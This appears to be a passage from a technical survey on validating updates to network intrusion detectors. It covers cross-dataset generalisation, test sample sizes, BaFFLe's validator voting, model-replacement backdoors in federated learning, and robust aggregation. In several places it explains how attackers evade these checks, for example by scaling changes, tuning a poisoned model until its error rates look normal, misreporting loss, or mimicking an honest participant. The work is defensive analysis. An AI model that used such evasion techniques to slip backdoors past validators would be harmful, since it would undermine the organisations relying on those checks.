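The highest scores may also be misleading. When Apruzzese and colleagues trained detectors only on attacks borrowed from other networks, most scored 99.9%. On one dataset, botnet detectors trained on the network's own attacks had scored only 83.4%. When all the attacks are borrowed, every flow from another network is an attack, so a detector can score well by learning to tell where a flow was recorded. Something as trivial as a different convention for port numbers might reveal this. The researchers found that detectors built for different networks relied on mostly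 different features to recognise one particular botnet, so the researchers could not rule out such clues.

A validator that borrows attacks for its test set could make the same mistake, and approve a candidate that has learned to recognise the dataset the attacks came from rather than the attacks themselves. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that network owners infect some of their own machines and check whether the detector detects the infections. This is a much better test, but few hospitals would agree to it.

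### Moving a whole detector

Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, took both the attacks and the harmless traffic from the new network. They used two traffic recordings by the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, one from 2017 with 14 machines and one from 2018 with 500 machines in Amazon's cloud. Each recording had an original and a corrected set of features, which made four datasets.

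The researchers trained four kinds of model on each dataset and scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100% for perfect detection and about zero for guessing. The average was 94.63% when training and test data came from the same dataset, and 29.35% when they came from different recordings. (The 29.35% average is correct only if one of its sixteen scores, reported as −15.32%, is actually positive. With the minus sign, the average would be 27.4%.) The institute used the same method to generate harmless traffic for both recordings, so a real hospital and a real bank may well differ more than these two networks did.

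Cantone and colleagues' results show how two networks could reach opposite verdicts on the same update, each correct for its own network. They trained a decision tree and a simpler linear model on the corrected 2018 data. On 2018 traffic, the tree scored 99.77% and the linear model 91.32%. On 2017 traffic, the tree scored 1.24% and the linear model 60.41%. If the linear model were the current version and the tree the candidate, a validator with the 2018 traffic would approve the update and one with the 2017 traffic would reject it.

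A detector may also transfer in one direction only. For one type of flooding attack, models trained on the corrected 2018 data were nearly perfect on the 2017 data, while models trained on the 2017 data were close to useless on the 2018 data. Cantone and colleagues suggest that one dataset may contain only a narrow variety of the attack. A detector trained on the more varied dataset would then recognise the attacks in the narrower one, but not the other way round.

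Some of the gap probably arises because the data is artificial. Nine of the sixteen same-dataset tests scored above 99.6%, which is suspiciously high. With a single feature the average was still 69.7%, and the researchers conclude that the attacks in each recording are too uniform. An earlier review, which they cite, also found errors in 6.67% of the 2017 labels and 7.53% of the 2018 labels, and in more than 75% for some attacks. The two datasets also contain different attacks. The original 2017 data has 158,804 flows from port scans, in which an attacker looks for open services, and the 2018 data has none. The institute chose which attacks to stage, so this does not measure how much real networks differ. However, a validator with the 2018 data could not have noticed that a candidate had stopped detecting port scans.

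Newer studies have found similar results. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) used ToN-IoT and another public dataset, UNSW-NB15. Random forests trained on UNSW-NB15 were 95.08% accurate on that dataset but 38.07% accurate on ToN-IoT. For those trained on ToN-IoT, accuracy fell from 99.79% on that dataset to 39.54% on UNSW-NB15. Part of the drop occurred because the cross-dataset tests used only the seven features that the datasets share, while the same-dataset tests used all of each dataset's features.

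*Evaluating the generalization of machine learning and deep learning* (2025) also reports that performance declined significantly on unseen datasets, and that a neural network transferred better than traditional models. In the other two studies a simple linear model sometimes transferred best, so there seems to be no reliable rule for choosing the type of model. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) treats the decline on unseen data as a recurring property of network intrusion detection.

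All these experiments are harsher than an ordinary update, because they move a model trained on one network to another. A commercial supplier may train on data from many customers, which ought to help. Cantone and colleagues describe a study with two datasets in which models trained on only one scored an average F1 of 9.36% on the other, while models trained on both averaged 95.63%. But in this and similar studies, researchers tested the models trained on combined data only on networks that had contributed to it. A hospital that shares no data with its supplier can't assume the same benefit.

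### What a fair comparison of updates requires

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues directly studied when a retrained model should replace the one in use. They used UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT and the 2017 recording that Cantone and colleagues used, and made the traffic change gradually from an old pattern to a new one. They ran each experiment with 30 sets of random draws.

Their score, balanced accuracy, is

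(recall + 100% − false-positive rate) / 2.

A detector with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% scores 97%. The formula weights recall and false-positive rate equally, which is convenient for research, but the operators of a real network may value them very differently.

What an operator really wants to know is whether the candidate will do better than the current model from now on. The researchers define the future value of an update over H later periods as

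V = w₁(B′₁ − B₁) + w₂(B′₂ − B₂) + … + w_H(B′_H − B_H).

B′ is the candidate's balanced accuracy in each period, B is the current model's, and the weights w add up to one. Installing the candidate is worthwhile if V is above zero, or above a higher threshold that accounts for the work of installation. If the candidate is 4 points better on the first day, equal on the second and 7 points worse on the third, then with equal weights V is (4 + 0 − 7) / 3 = −1. The update does harm, although a test on the first day would have favoured it. No validator can know V when it votes. A test on recent traffic is only a substitute, and a poor one if the traffic is changing quickly.

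In the first experiments, updates often did harm, mainly because every candidate was trained on data that used the old model's feature scaling. The software rescaled each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its typical spread, both calculated from the old traffic. Suppose flows once had 10 packets on average with a spread of 5, and now have 200 with a spread of 50. On the old scale, the new values have an average of 38 and a spread of 10, whereas a fresh scale would give 0 and 1. The classifier measured similarity between flows by the distance between their features, so one inflated feature could outweigh the rest.

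The researchers then let each candidate calculate its scaling from its own training data. The table shows how much balanced accuracy changed, in points, when the operator installed every update instead of none.

| Changing traffic | Scaling from the old traffic | Candidate's own scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recording, port scans | +6.31 | +7.21 |
| UNSW-NB15, reconnaissance | +1.39 | +2.55 |
| ToN-IoT, scanning | −4.95 | +1.03 |

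A validator that tested the ToN-IoT candidates with the old scaling would have rejected updates that were good on average. This mistake is easy to make because reusing the existing preparation code seems to keep the comparison fair.

Even when the traffic had not changed, updating to a candidate lowered performance by 1.70, 0.65 and 0.24 points on the three datasets. The candidates had learned from 512 examples each of attacks and harmless traffic, and the current model from 2,000 of each. With nothing new to learn, the candidates were slightly worse because they had less training data. When they were trained on 2,000 examples of each class, the differences were +0.19, −0.02 and −0.01 points, as expected from two models trained in the same way on the same kind of data.

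On changing traffic, the larger training set brought the gains of 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points mentioned earlier. A previous run had given gains of 0.82, 1.66 and 1.00 points, but a check then found identical records in the training and test data. Depending on the dataset, 11% to 36% of rows repeated another row. The later run kept all copies of a record together in either the training or the test data. Because the two runs also used different random draws, the researchers do not attribute the whole difference to the duplicates. The check also found 403 groups of identical records in UNSW-NB15 with conflicting labels, so no detector could have classified every record in those groups correctly.

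### Whether testing first is worth it

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also tried testing each candidate on 32 freshly labelled flows and installing it only if it beat the current model. When candidates were trained on the smaller set and the traffic had not changed, this avoided nearly all the harm, recovering 1.67 of the 1.70 points lost on the port-scan data.

Once candidates had as much training data as the current model, the test had no measurable benefit on average, and it lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on UNSW-NB15 traffic that changed. Testing routine updates from a competent supplier is therefore unlikely to improve average accuracy. The better reason to test is that it may stop a rare bad update, a benefit that an average over ordinary updates would barely reflect.

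In the thirteen replays of real traffic in time order, updating every time never did worse than never updating, so too much caution can lose much of the available gain. In the Wednesday-to-Friday replay, installing every update gained 35.29 points, and the simple 32-flow test kept 28.81 of them. A much stricter rule, which required statistical proof that the candidate was better, kept only 0.91 because it almost never approved an update. Where the current model was still working well, the 32-flow test did better than updating every time on two UNSW-NB15 replays, gaining 11.13 points against 8.35 in one of them. It did slightly worse on a replay within Wednesday's traffic, gaining 5.77 points against 6.47.

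Thirteen replays are too few to show that harmful updates are rare. ToN-IoT, where the harm was largest in the original experiments, has no timestamps, so the researchers could not replay it.

They also assume that nobody manipulates the training data, the alarms that prompt an update or the test data, and they do not claim that their tests defend against poisoning. In one early experiment, the test still avoided harm after they randomly flipped up to 40% of its labels, but an attacker would choose the few labels that hide the attack.

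### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose the candidate's true recall is 90%, down from 95%, so it misses twice as many attacks. A validator is more likely to notice the drop if it has more labelled attacks.

The standard error measures how much a result varies by chance from sample to sample. If each model runs on its own 100 attacks and all the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

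√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 100) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

The fall of 5 points is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 attacks per model, the standard error shrinks to about 1.2 points, and the same fall is about 4.3 standard errors. A common rule is to reject a candidate only when the fall exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which wrongly rejects an equally good candidate one time in twenty. Under this rule, the validator will miss this fault about 62% of the time with 100 attacks per model and less than 1% of the time with 1,000.

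Running both models on the same attacks can make a difference between them easier to detect, because neither model can happen to get a harder sample. The attacks that both models catch or both miss cancel out, and only the disagreements matter. Suppose the current model misses 5 of 100 attacks, and the candidate misses the same 5 and 5 more. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors. If the candidate instead catches those 5 and misses 10 others, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, the same as with separate samples. Sharing the sample helps most when the two models make similar mistakes, as successive versions of one detector often will.

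The calculation fails if the samples are not independent. A single port scan can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and a detector will probably catch all of them or none. A thousand flows from ten attacks may provide little more evidence than ten independent samples, so validators should count separate attacks as well as flows.

Attacks are also hard to find. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, analysts who inspect events at random must look at about a million to find 1,000 attacks. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues estimate that looking first where a detector has raised alarms cuts this work by a factor of five to eight. They used this method only to find training examples, and kept a separate random sample for the test. If a validator filled its test set with the current model's own alarms, that model would have perfect recall, because every attack in the set would be one it had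 already detected, and almost any candidate would look worse.

### How many false alarms a small change causes

Networks have plenty of harmless events, but here much smaller changes matter. If the false-positive rate rises by 0.01 percentage points, a network with ten million harmless events a day gets

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000

more false alarms a day. At five minutes each, that is more than 80 hours of analysts' time every day.

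A small test set will not reveal this increase, because the candidate would raise an average of only one extra false alarm per 10,000 harmless events. If the false-alarm rate starts at 0.1% and the models run on separate samples, the validator needs about 1.9 million harmless events per model for the increase to equal three standard errors.

The validator can avoid labelling every event by running the candidate silently beside the current model for a day and listing the events that only one of them flags. If the candidate only adds alarms, the list has about 1,000 entries, and analysts can check a random hundred to see whether they are false alarms or attacks that the current model missed. A rise in false alarms therefore takes much less work to detect than a fall in recall. Each network in a group might sensibly measure its own false alarms, while the group pools examples of attacks to measure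 recall.

### What validators must agree on beforehand

Verdicts are comparable only if the validators agree on four things before they see any results. One is how to prepare the data. Each model should run with its own scaling, and every network should use the same software and units to turn traffic into flows. No model should be tested on records used to train it.

The group also needs minimum sample sizes for both separate attacks and harmless events. A network that has too few of either should report that it has too little evidence. If it reports an approval instead, a quorum that counts approvals will count that lack of evidence as support for the update.

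The choice of metric can make a useless detector look respectable. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, a linear model trained on UNSW-NB15 was 77.79% accurate on ToN-IoT and caught 99.82% of attacks. Its published scores imply that it also flagged practically every harmless flow. About 78% of the flows were attacks, so a detector that flags everything would be about 78% accurate. The linear model's balanced accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately is safer, because a network can then weigh them as it likes and others can see how it did so.

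Finally, the validators need a threshold for how large a change must be and how certain they must be of it. Suppose three validators each measured one of the three gains from the larger training set, 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 points. If any gain is enough, all three approve. If the gain must be at least half a point, two approve. If the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above half a point, only one approves, because the interval around 0.53 runs from 0.27 to 0.79. A supplier that could choose the threshold afterwards could pick the one that favoured its update, so the group should fix the threshold before turning the verdicts into a vote.

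## BaFFLe: participants vote on a jointly trained model

Once validators have comparable verdicts, they need a rule for turning them into a decision. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) designed one for federated learning in *BaFFLe*. Participants vote on each new version of the model they train together, and the vote can tolerate specified numbers of liars and honest mistakes.

### One round of federated learning

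A server coordinates the training. At the start of a round it picks some participants and sends them the current model. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends back the change, which is the difference between its trained copy and the model it received. The server averages the changes and adds the average to the current model. If G is the current model and L₁ to L_n are the n locally trained copies, the new joint model is

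G′ = G + [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (L_n − G)] / n.

Suppose one of the model's numbers is 2.0, and training changes it to 2.3 at a hospital, 2.1 at a university and 1.9 at a bank. The changes are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, which average +0.1. If the server adds the full average, the number becomes 2.1 in the new joint model. The server can also add only a fraction of the average. A real model has thousands or millions of such numbers.

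A participant's change can leak information about its data, so many systems use secure aggregation, a procedure that lets the server compute the sum of the changes without seeing any individual change. In a simple version, the hospital and the university agree on a random number that only they know. The hospital adds it to its change and the university subtracts it. Every other pair of participants does the same with its own number. Each message looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel when it adds the messages up.

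Secure aggregation also hides an attacker. When the server averages ten changes, it divides each by ten, so an attacker who multiplies its own change by ten cancels the division. If the other nine changes are small, the new joint model is almost exactly the one the attacker wanted. This attack, called model replacement, can let one participant plant a backdoor in a single round.

### How the validators reach a verdict

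BaFFLe adds a check at the end of each round:

1. The server picks n validators at random and sends them the new joint model together with a series of recently accepted ones.
2. Each validator runs all these models on its own labelled data and counts the errors for each class, meaning each category that the model can assign. It records two shares per class: the samples that belong to the class but that the model puts elsewhere, and the samples that the model wrongly puts in the class.
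3. It calculates how these shares changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, each step from one model to the next gives a list of 20 numbers.
4. It scores how unusual the latest list is compared with the earlier ones, and votes to reject the new model if the score is too high.
5. The server discards the new model if at least q validators vote to reject it, and otherwise accepts it.

The score in step 4 is the local outlier factor, which compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. If past changes typically lie about one unit from their neighbours and the new change lies three units away, the factor is roughly 3. A factor near 1 means the new change is in line with past ones. Validators do not need a fixed limit on changes in error rates, because the comparison adjusts to the size of recent changes. In the main experiments,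 each validator looked back over 20 changes, compared the new one with its ten nearest neighbours, and set its threshold at the average factor of the last five accepted updates.

The quorum q is the number of rejections needed to reject a model. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the server accept a model by default when some validators do not reply. An attacker who can knock validators offline could therefore get a bad update accepted more easily.

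The check works with secure aggregation because validators need only the joint model, not anyone's individual change. But nobody learns who caused a round to fail, so the server has to discard the honest participants' work too. If ten of 100 participants are attackers and the server picks ten contributors at random, at least one attacker takes part in about two thirds of rounds. If an attacker submitted a change bound to fail the vote in each of those rounds, training would slow to about a third of its normal pace.

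### Why private data hinders an attacker

An attacker can test a backdoored model before submitting it and adjust it until the error rates look normal, but only on data it has. If it controls the university's machines, it can make sure that the model behaves normally on the university's traffic, but it does not know how the model will behave on the bank's. Planting a backdoor often shifts errors on other inputs too, and BaFFLe relies on some validators having data that reveals this shift, even if none of them has an example of the backdoor itself.

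The protection is weaker if the attacker has data similar to the validators', for example because it has already broken into several of them and recorded their traffic. It also fails against a backdoor so narrow that it doesn't change how the model handles any other input.

The check would cause trouble for an intrusion detector partly because it gives rare classes little influence. Andreina and colleagues define the error shares as fractions of all the validator's samples. Suppose a validator has 10,000 events, of which ten are attacks. If a new model misses five attacks where the old one missed one, the share of missed attacks rises by only 0.04 percentage points. If false alarms happen to rise from 20 to 40, their share rises by 0.2 points, five times as much. Dividing by the size of each class would fix this, although ten attacks would still be too few to judge a model reliably.

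The other difficulty is that the outlier factor reacts to improvements as well as damage. The design relies on honest models improving only a little in each round, but intrusion detectors sometimes need to improve a lot in one round, as in the Wednesday-to-Friday replay. Validators whose data included the new attack would probably have found that update very unusual. They could look only at errors that increased, but they would have to test whether attackers can exploit the looser rule.

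### Deriving the quorum

Suppose n_M of the n validators lie, the other n − n_M are honest, and a share ρ of the honest ones judge correctly.

When the update is poisoned, the liars approve it. The only objections come from honest validators who judge correctly, and there are ρ(n − n_M) of them. To reject the update, the quorum must be no larger than that:

q ≤ ρ(n − n_M).

When the update is clean, the liars object to it, and the honest validators who judge wrongly join them. To accept the update, the quorum must be larger than their combined number:

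n_M + (1 − ρ)(n − n_M) < q.

Together, these give the condition

n_M + (1 − ρ)(n − n_M) < q ≤ ρ(n − n_M).

If three of ten validators lie and 80% of the honest ones judge correctly, the left side is 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.4 and the right side is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so the quorum q must be 5. If four lie, the left side is 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 and the right side is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so no quorum works.

Rearranging the condition shows that a suitable quorum can exist only if

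n_M < n(2ρ − 1) / (2ρ).

If honest validators never err, the group can tolerate liars as long as they make up less than half of it. Honest mistakes lower that limit. It falls to 37.5% of the group when honest validators vote correctly 80% of the time (ρ = 0.8), to about 17% at ρ = 0.6, and to zero at ρ = 0.5.

Later in the paper, Andreina and colleagues give a higher estimate of how many lying validators the group can tolerate. In their hardest tests, up to five of the ten validators misjudged a poisoned model, and they calculate that the group could still tolerate three liars. That calculation requires only that the honest validators who judge correctly outnumber the liars, and it leaves out honest validators who object to clean updates. If half the honest validators judge correctly, the paper's quorum condition allows no liars. The two results agree only if honest validators never object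 to clean updates.

### Why expected numbers mislead

The condition uses expected numbers. With seven honest validators and ρ = 0.8, an average of 5.6 judge correctly, but in any one round the number may be four or seven. If their errors are independent, the number follows a binomial distribution. For q = 5, the chance of rejecting a poisoned update is the chance that at least five of the seven judge correctly:

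21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.85.

For a clean update, the three liars already supply three of the five objections. Two honest mistakes are enough to reject it, and the chance of at least two is

1 − 0.8⁷ − 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 ≈ 0.42.

So the only quorum that satisfies the condition lets through about 15% of poisoned updates and rejects about 42% of clean ones. The neighbouring quorums make one of these errors rarer and the other more common:

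| Quorum q | Poisoned updates rejected | Clean updates rejected when the liars object |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 79% |
| 5 | 85% | 42% |
| 6 | 58% | 15% |
| 7 | 21% | 3% |

The right-hand column shows a worst case. If the dishonest participants lie only when they want to pass a backdoor, a quorum of five rejects fewer than 1% of clean updates.

Larger groups do much better because chance variations matter less. With 100 validators, 30 of whom lie, and a quorum of 50, the group would reject about 97% of poisoned updates and 5% of clean ones. But organisations that share a defence system may not have 100 validators. For the four organisations from the first section, one of which lies, the condition gives a quorum of q = 2. They would reject about 90% of poisoned updates, and the liar could get about 49% of clean ones rejected. Errors shared by several validators would make these figures worse.

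The number of liars on a panel also varies, because the server draws the validators at random. If 20 of 100 participants are liars, a panel of ten has two on average, but about 11% of panels have four or more. With four liars, a quorum of five lets through about a third of poisoned updates. An attacker can try over many rounds of training and needs to succeed only once.

### The experiments of 2020

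Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on two image datasets. They divided CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, among 100 participants. For FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters, they had 3,550 participants. In each round, ten participants trained the model and ten validated it. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST, it made the model mistake one whole class for another. These tests are not evidence of how BaFFLe would perform in intrusion detection, where attacks are rare and opponents adapt.

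The BaFFLe paper compares voting by participants with a check by the server on its own small dataset, and with a combination of the two in which the server has one vote. The table gives the results with a quorum of five and a look-back of 20 changes. Its ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the server and the participants.

| Who checks | CIFAR-10: clean updates rejected | FEMNIST: clean updates rejected | Poisoned updates missed |
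|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Server | 11.4–19.3% | 0–17.9% | 0% |
| Both | 2.9–4.3% | 0% | 0% |

The clear benefit of voting was fewer false alarms, as expected if the validators' errors were mostly independent. If ten validators each objected to 15% of clean updates, and their errors were independent, five or more would object to the same clean update only about 1% of the time.

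Each zero in the last column comes from at most fifteen attacks, because each experiment had three poisoned updates and the researchers ran it five times. Even with no misses in fifteen attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 18%. The result also depended heavily on the look-back. With ten changes instead of 20, every configuration missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, voting by participants missed between 20% and 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results, which an operator facing an unknown attack could not do.

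The paper also tests an attacker who knows the look-back and the quorum, and adjusts each poisoned model until it passes the check on the attacker's own data. The text reports that BaFFLe caught between 95% and 100% of these attacks, but the detailed results are a little worse. Voting by participants missed 11.1% of them in one of the three data splits and none in the other two. The server alone missed a third in two of the splits, and the combination missed none. The results still support the idea that data unknown to the attacker makes evasion harder.

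In another test, BaFFLe's check began only after 530 rounds, when the attacker had already poisoned the model twice. On CIFAR-10 those early backdoors faded within a round because the model was still changing quickly. BaFFLe caught nearly all later attempts, missing one on FEMNIST.

A single participant carried out each attack, so the experiments do not show how well the vote works when several validators lie together. The check also required a fairly large download from each selected participant, about 200 megabytes of past models, although compression could cut this to about 20.

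### Trust weighting in intrusion detectors

Two recent systems use federated learning for intrusion detection and try to limit the influence of bad participants. In both, the server weights each participant's change, and nobody votes on the result.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENTENTE*, train detectors that treat a network as a graph, with machines as points and their communications as lines. The detector looks for unusual lines, such as an office computer that suddenly connects to a server it has never used. The server weights each participant's model by

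0.8 × graph similarity + 0.2 × model similarity × distance.

Graph similarity measures how closely the participant's graph resembles a random reference graph from the server. Model similarity compares the directions of the participant's model and the previous joint model, and distance measures how far apart the two models are, capped at 5. The formula is odd for a defence because a participant whose model is further from the previous joint model gets a larger weight, up to the cap. Participants also calculate their own graph similarity, so a dishonest one could overstate it.

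The protection comes from norm bounding, in which the server measures the length of each change and shrinks any that exceeds a limit. If the limit is 5, the server shrinks a change of length 50 to one-tenth of its size, so an attacker gains nothing by multiplying its change by 100. The server must see each change separately, which ordinary secure aggregation would prevent.

Xu and colleagues used three large collections of network logs, which are much more relevant than BaFFLe's pictures. One, called LANL, has more than a billion events from 17,649 machines and users over 58 days. But the researchers created the groups themselves, by clustering each collection into between two and five groups, and up to 15 in a test of scale. The logs did not come from separate organisations that had agreed to train together.

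In the poisoning test, one participant added the malicious connections it planned to make later to its own training logs, so that the detector would learn to treat them as normal. It then multiplied its change by up to 100. With norm bounding, 9.3% of malicious connections on LANL escaped detection. Without it, up to 40.6% escaped, and under the strongest attack training broke down completely. On OpTC, another of the collections, between 13% and 18% escaped with norm bounding, while 28% escaped without it under the mildest attack.

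The results do not include the share that escapes detection when nobody attacks, so it is unclear how much the attack contributed. On LANL the figure was 9.3% at every attack strength, which suggests that the detector might have missed those connections anyway. The detector also raised a great many false alarms on LANL, where its average precision (the share of alarms that are real, averaged over a range of alarm thresholds) was about 0.7%. On OpTC its average precision was 83%, better than the 70% of a detector trained on all the data in one place.

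Norm bounding limits the size of each update but not its direction. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes attacks that add a small, consistent bias in every round. No single change looks suspicious, but the bias accumulates until the model fails. Xu and colleagues tested only one type of attack, by one participant, and left others to future work. Gradual attacks might also work against BaFFLe, because it compares each model with recent ones that the attacker may already have influenced.

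Jamshidi, Abdul-Wahab and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection with Semantic Disagreement and Trust-Aware Aggregation*, give more weight to participants whose models fit well. Three language models turn descriptions of attack types into lists of numbers, and participants train a small model to match their traffic to these lists. Each participant reports its loss, a measure of how poor the match is, and the server sets its trust score at one divided by the loss. (It also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and smooths the scores over several rounds.)

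A participant can easily exploit this by reporting a falsely low loss. Suppose three honest participants each report a loss of 0.5, which gives each a trust score of 2. A fourth falsely reports 0.01 and gets a score of 100. Once the smoothing has caught up, the fourth participant has 100/106, or 94%, of the total weight. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme assumes honest reports and gives no full guarantee against Byzantine participants, although elsewhere they claim it limits poisoning unless attackers control a majority.

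The paper reports 82.8% accuracy on types of attack absent from the training data, compared with 77.1% without trust weighting. It is hard to give these figures much weight because the paper names no dataset, reports no poisoning experiment, and gives average "cosine similarities" of 1.47 and 1.12, although a cosine cannot exceed 1.

A server could check a reported loss by asking other participants to run the same model on their own data. This would apply BaFFLe's vote to each participant's model rather than the jointly trained one, so participants would have to reveal their individual changes.

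### Training without a trusted server

In BaFFLe, everyone has to trust the server. A dishonest server could pick validators it controls, send the validators a clean model and everyone else a poisoned one, or miscount the votes.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, remove the server. Each participant keeps its own copy of the model and sends its proposed change directly to all the others. Messages may take any amount of time to arrive, and under those conditions exact agreement is impossible. The researchers therefore ask for something weaker, which they call averaging agreement. Let D be the largest distance between the starting values of any two honest participants. A deterministic protocol has to ensure that:

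- after N steps of refinement, the honest participants' values lie within D/2^N of each other;
- the average of those values lies within C × D of the average they started with, where C is a constant that depends on the protocol.

The participants can thus bring their values as close together as they like, but the value they agree on may be somewhat wrong. The possible error grows with the differences between honest participants.

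The paper's main result is that averaging agreement and this kind of joint training are equivalent, meaning that a protocol that solves one can solve the other with practically the same C. To train a model, participants run averaging agreement on their proposed changes, apply the result, and then run averaging agreement again on their copies of the model so that the copies do not drift apart.

One of the two protocols in the paper needs only 3f + 1 participants to withstand f liars, the fewest possible. For each number in the model, a participant discards the f largest and f smallest values it has received and averages the rest. Suppose three honest organisations propose 1, 2 and 3, a liar proposes 100, and everybody receives all four values. Each organisation discards 1 and 100 and averages 2 and 3, which gives 2.5. The honest average is 2. If the liar proposes 3 instead of 100, the result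 is still 2.5, so exaggerating gains it nothing. It still shifts the result by 0.5, and it can do this only because the honest values differ. (The protocol also makes sure that a liar cannot send different values to different participants.)

The other protocol averages only the group of values that lie closest together. It needs at least 6f + 1 participants, but its error is close to the smallest possible when nearly everyone is honest.

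If there is no limit on delay, no protocol can guarantee an error below 2f/h times D, where h is the number of honest participants. That minimum is about 2% of D with one liar among 100 participants and about 67% with one among four, so a small group can guarantee very little unless its members' data are similar.

Removing the server also slows training. In tests on image data, with protection against one liar, the closest-group protocol ran up to 1.7 times slower than plain averaging when all participants had similar data, and almost three times slower when the protocol allowed for different data. The discarding protocol was more than ten times slower. The participants' final models are also only nearly identical, so their hashes would differ and comparing them would no longer expose a split view.

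### Why an unusual honest network looks like an attacker

Five networks might train an intrusion detector together, with four proposing similar changes. The fifth, which belongs to an electricity company, might propose a change that makes the detector treat a certain kind of control message as harmless. The company may need this because its equipment sends such messages all day, or an attacker may have taken over its machines and want to use those messages later without setting off an alarm. The proposed change could be identical in both cases. If the other networks ignore it, the company may get many false alarms, but if they accept it, they may be installing a backdoor.

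A small calculation shows why no formula can solve this. Suppose four networks propose 0 and the fifth proposes 10. The honest average is 0 if the fifth is lying and 2 if all five are honest. A formula given only these five numbers must return the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 1 in one of them.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version. Let δ be the share of participants who lie, and let ζ² be the average squared distance between an honest participant's ideal change and the honest average. Training is finished when the honest changes average to zero. For every training method there are cases in which the square of that average cannot fall below a fixed multiple of δζ², however long training continues. Halving the share of liars halves this limit, and halving the differences between honest participants cuts it to a quarter.

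Methods that discard unusual changes can do harm even when every participant is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 such participants, who had different data, and made some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy. Three well-known robust methods reached only 80% to 90%, because the model learned only the two or three most common digits. In an intrusion detector, the missed classes could be attacks that only one or two networks have seen, which the others most need to learn about.

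An attacker can also exploit these methods without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, as Karimireddy and colleagues call it, the liars all copy one honest participant. That participant's data then count several times, and no filter can remove the copies without also removing the original. With five liars among 25 participants, each holding different data, plain averaging still reached 92.7% accuracy, while Krum, which picks the change closest to its neighbours, fell to 37.3%.

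Their remedy, called bucketing, puts the changes into small random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust method to the averages. The averages resemble each other more than the original changes did, so the method is less likely to discard an honest minority. Under the mimic attack, groups of two raised Krum's accuracy from 37.3% to 53.2% and a geometric-median method's from 78.9% to 91.2%. However, one liar can corrupt its whole group's average, so groups of two can double the share of bad inputs. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing reduces the differences only on average. Liars have their best opportunity in the rounds where the random groups do not reduce them at all.

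The limit has one important exception, which applies when a single model is flexible enough to fit every honest participant's data. The honest changes then shrink towards zero and become more alike as training proceeds, so a liar who keeps pushing in another direction stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can then reach the best model if there are not too many liars. They argue that most realistic deep learning uses models this flexible.

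In intrusion detection, a single model may often be unable to fit every network's data. No model can fit both labels when identical records are labelled differently, as some in UNSW-NB15 are. The same problem arises when a bank labels large night-time uploads as theft and a university labels them as routine. Adding features that describe the kind of network would help, because the model could then learn both rules. Participants could also share only part of the model and let each network adjust the rest to its own traffic, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues say their framework allows. But then the networks would no longer run the same detector, and the university could learn less about its own version from the bank's approval.

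## Intrusion detectors that test their peers before trusting them

BaFFLe gives every validator one vote, regardless of how accurate its earlier verdicts were. In a collaborative intrusion detection network, each detector keeps its own record of how well other detectors (its peers) have answered its queries, and relies mainly on those with a good record. These networks judge suspicious events rather than updates, but they face a similar problem. A detector requests advice when it can't classify an event itself, so it can't easily check whether the advice is good.

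*Dirichlet-Based Trust Management for Effective Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (Fung, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) presents the main design. It connects detectors that each protect a single machine and may come from different suppliers. When a detector detects suspicious behaviour but can't determine whether to raise an alarm, it sends a description to the peers on its acquaintance list, and can leave out some details for those it trusts less. Each peer replies with a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (highly dangerous), and the detector combines the replies.

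### Questions with known answers

A detector finds out which peers give good advice by mixing test messages with its real requests. A test message looks like a real request, but the sender already knows the answer. Test messages can be based on a central database of known malware, a past intrusion that an administrator has confirmed, or attacks on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract them. The detector also judges peers on their answers to real requests, but only after an administrator has established what the event was.

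The detector scores each answer by how satisfactory it is. Let r be the correct answer, a the peer's answer and d the difficulty of the question, all between 0 and 1. With the settings used in the simulations,

satisfaction = 1 − (e / m)^d.

The error e is a − r if the answer is too high and 1.5 × (r − a) if it is too low, so understating a danger produces a larger error than overstating it by the same amount. The largest possible error, m, is the larger of 1 − r and 1.5r.

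For an event with a true danger of 0.6 and a difficulty of 0.5, an answer of 0.9 scores 0.42 and an answer of 0.3 scores 0.29. On an easy question with a difficulty of 0.1, an answer of 0.3 would score only 0.07.

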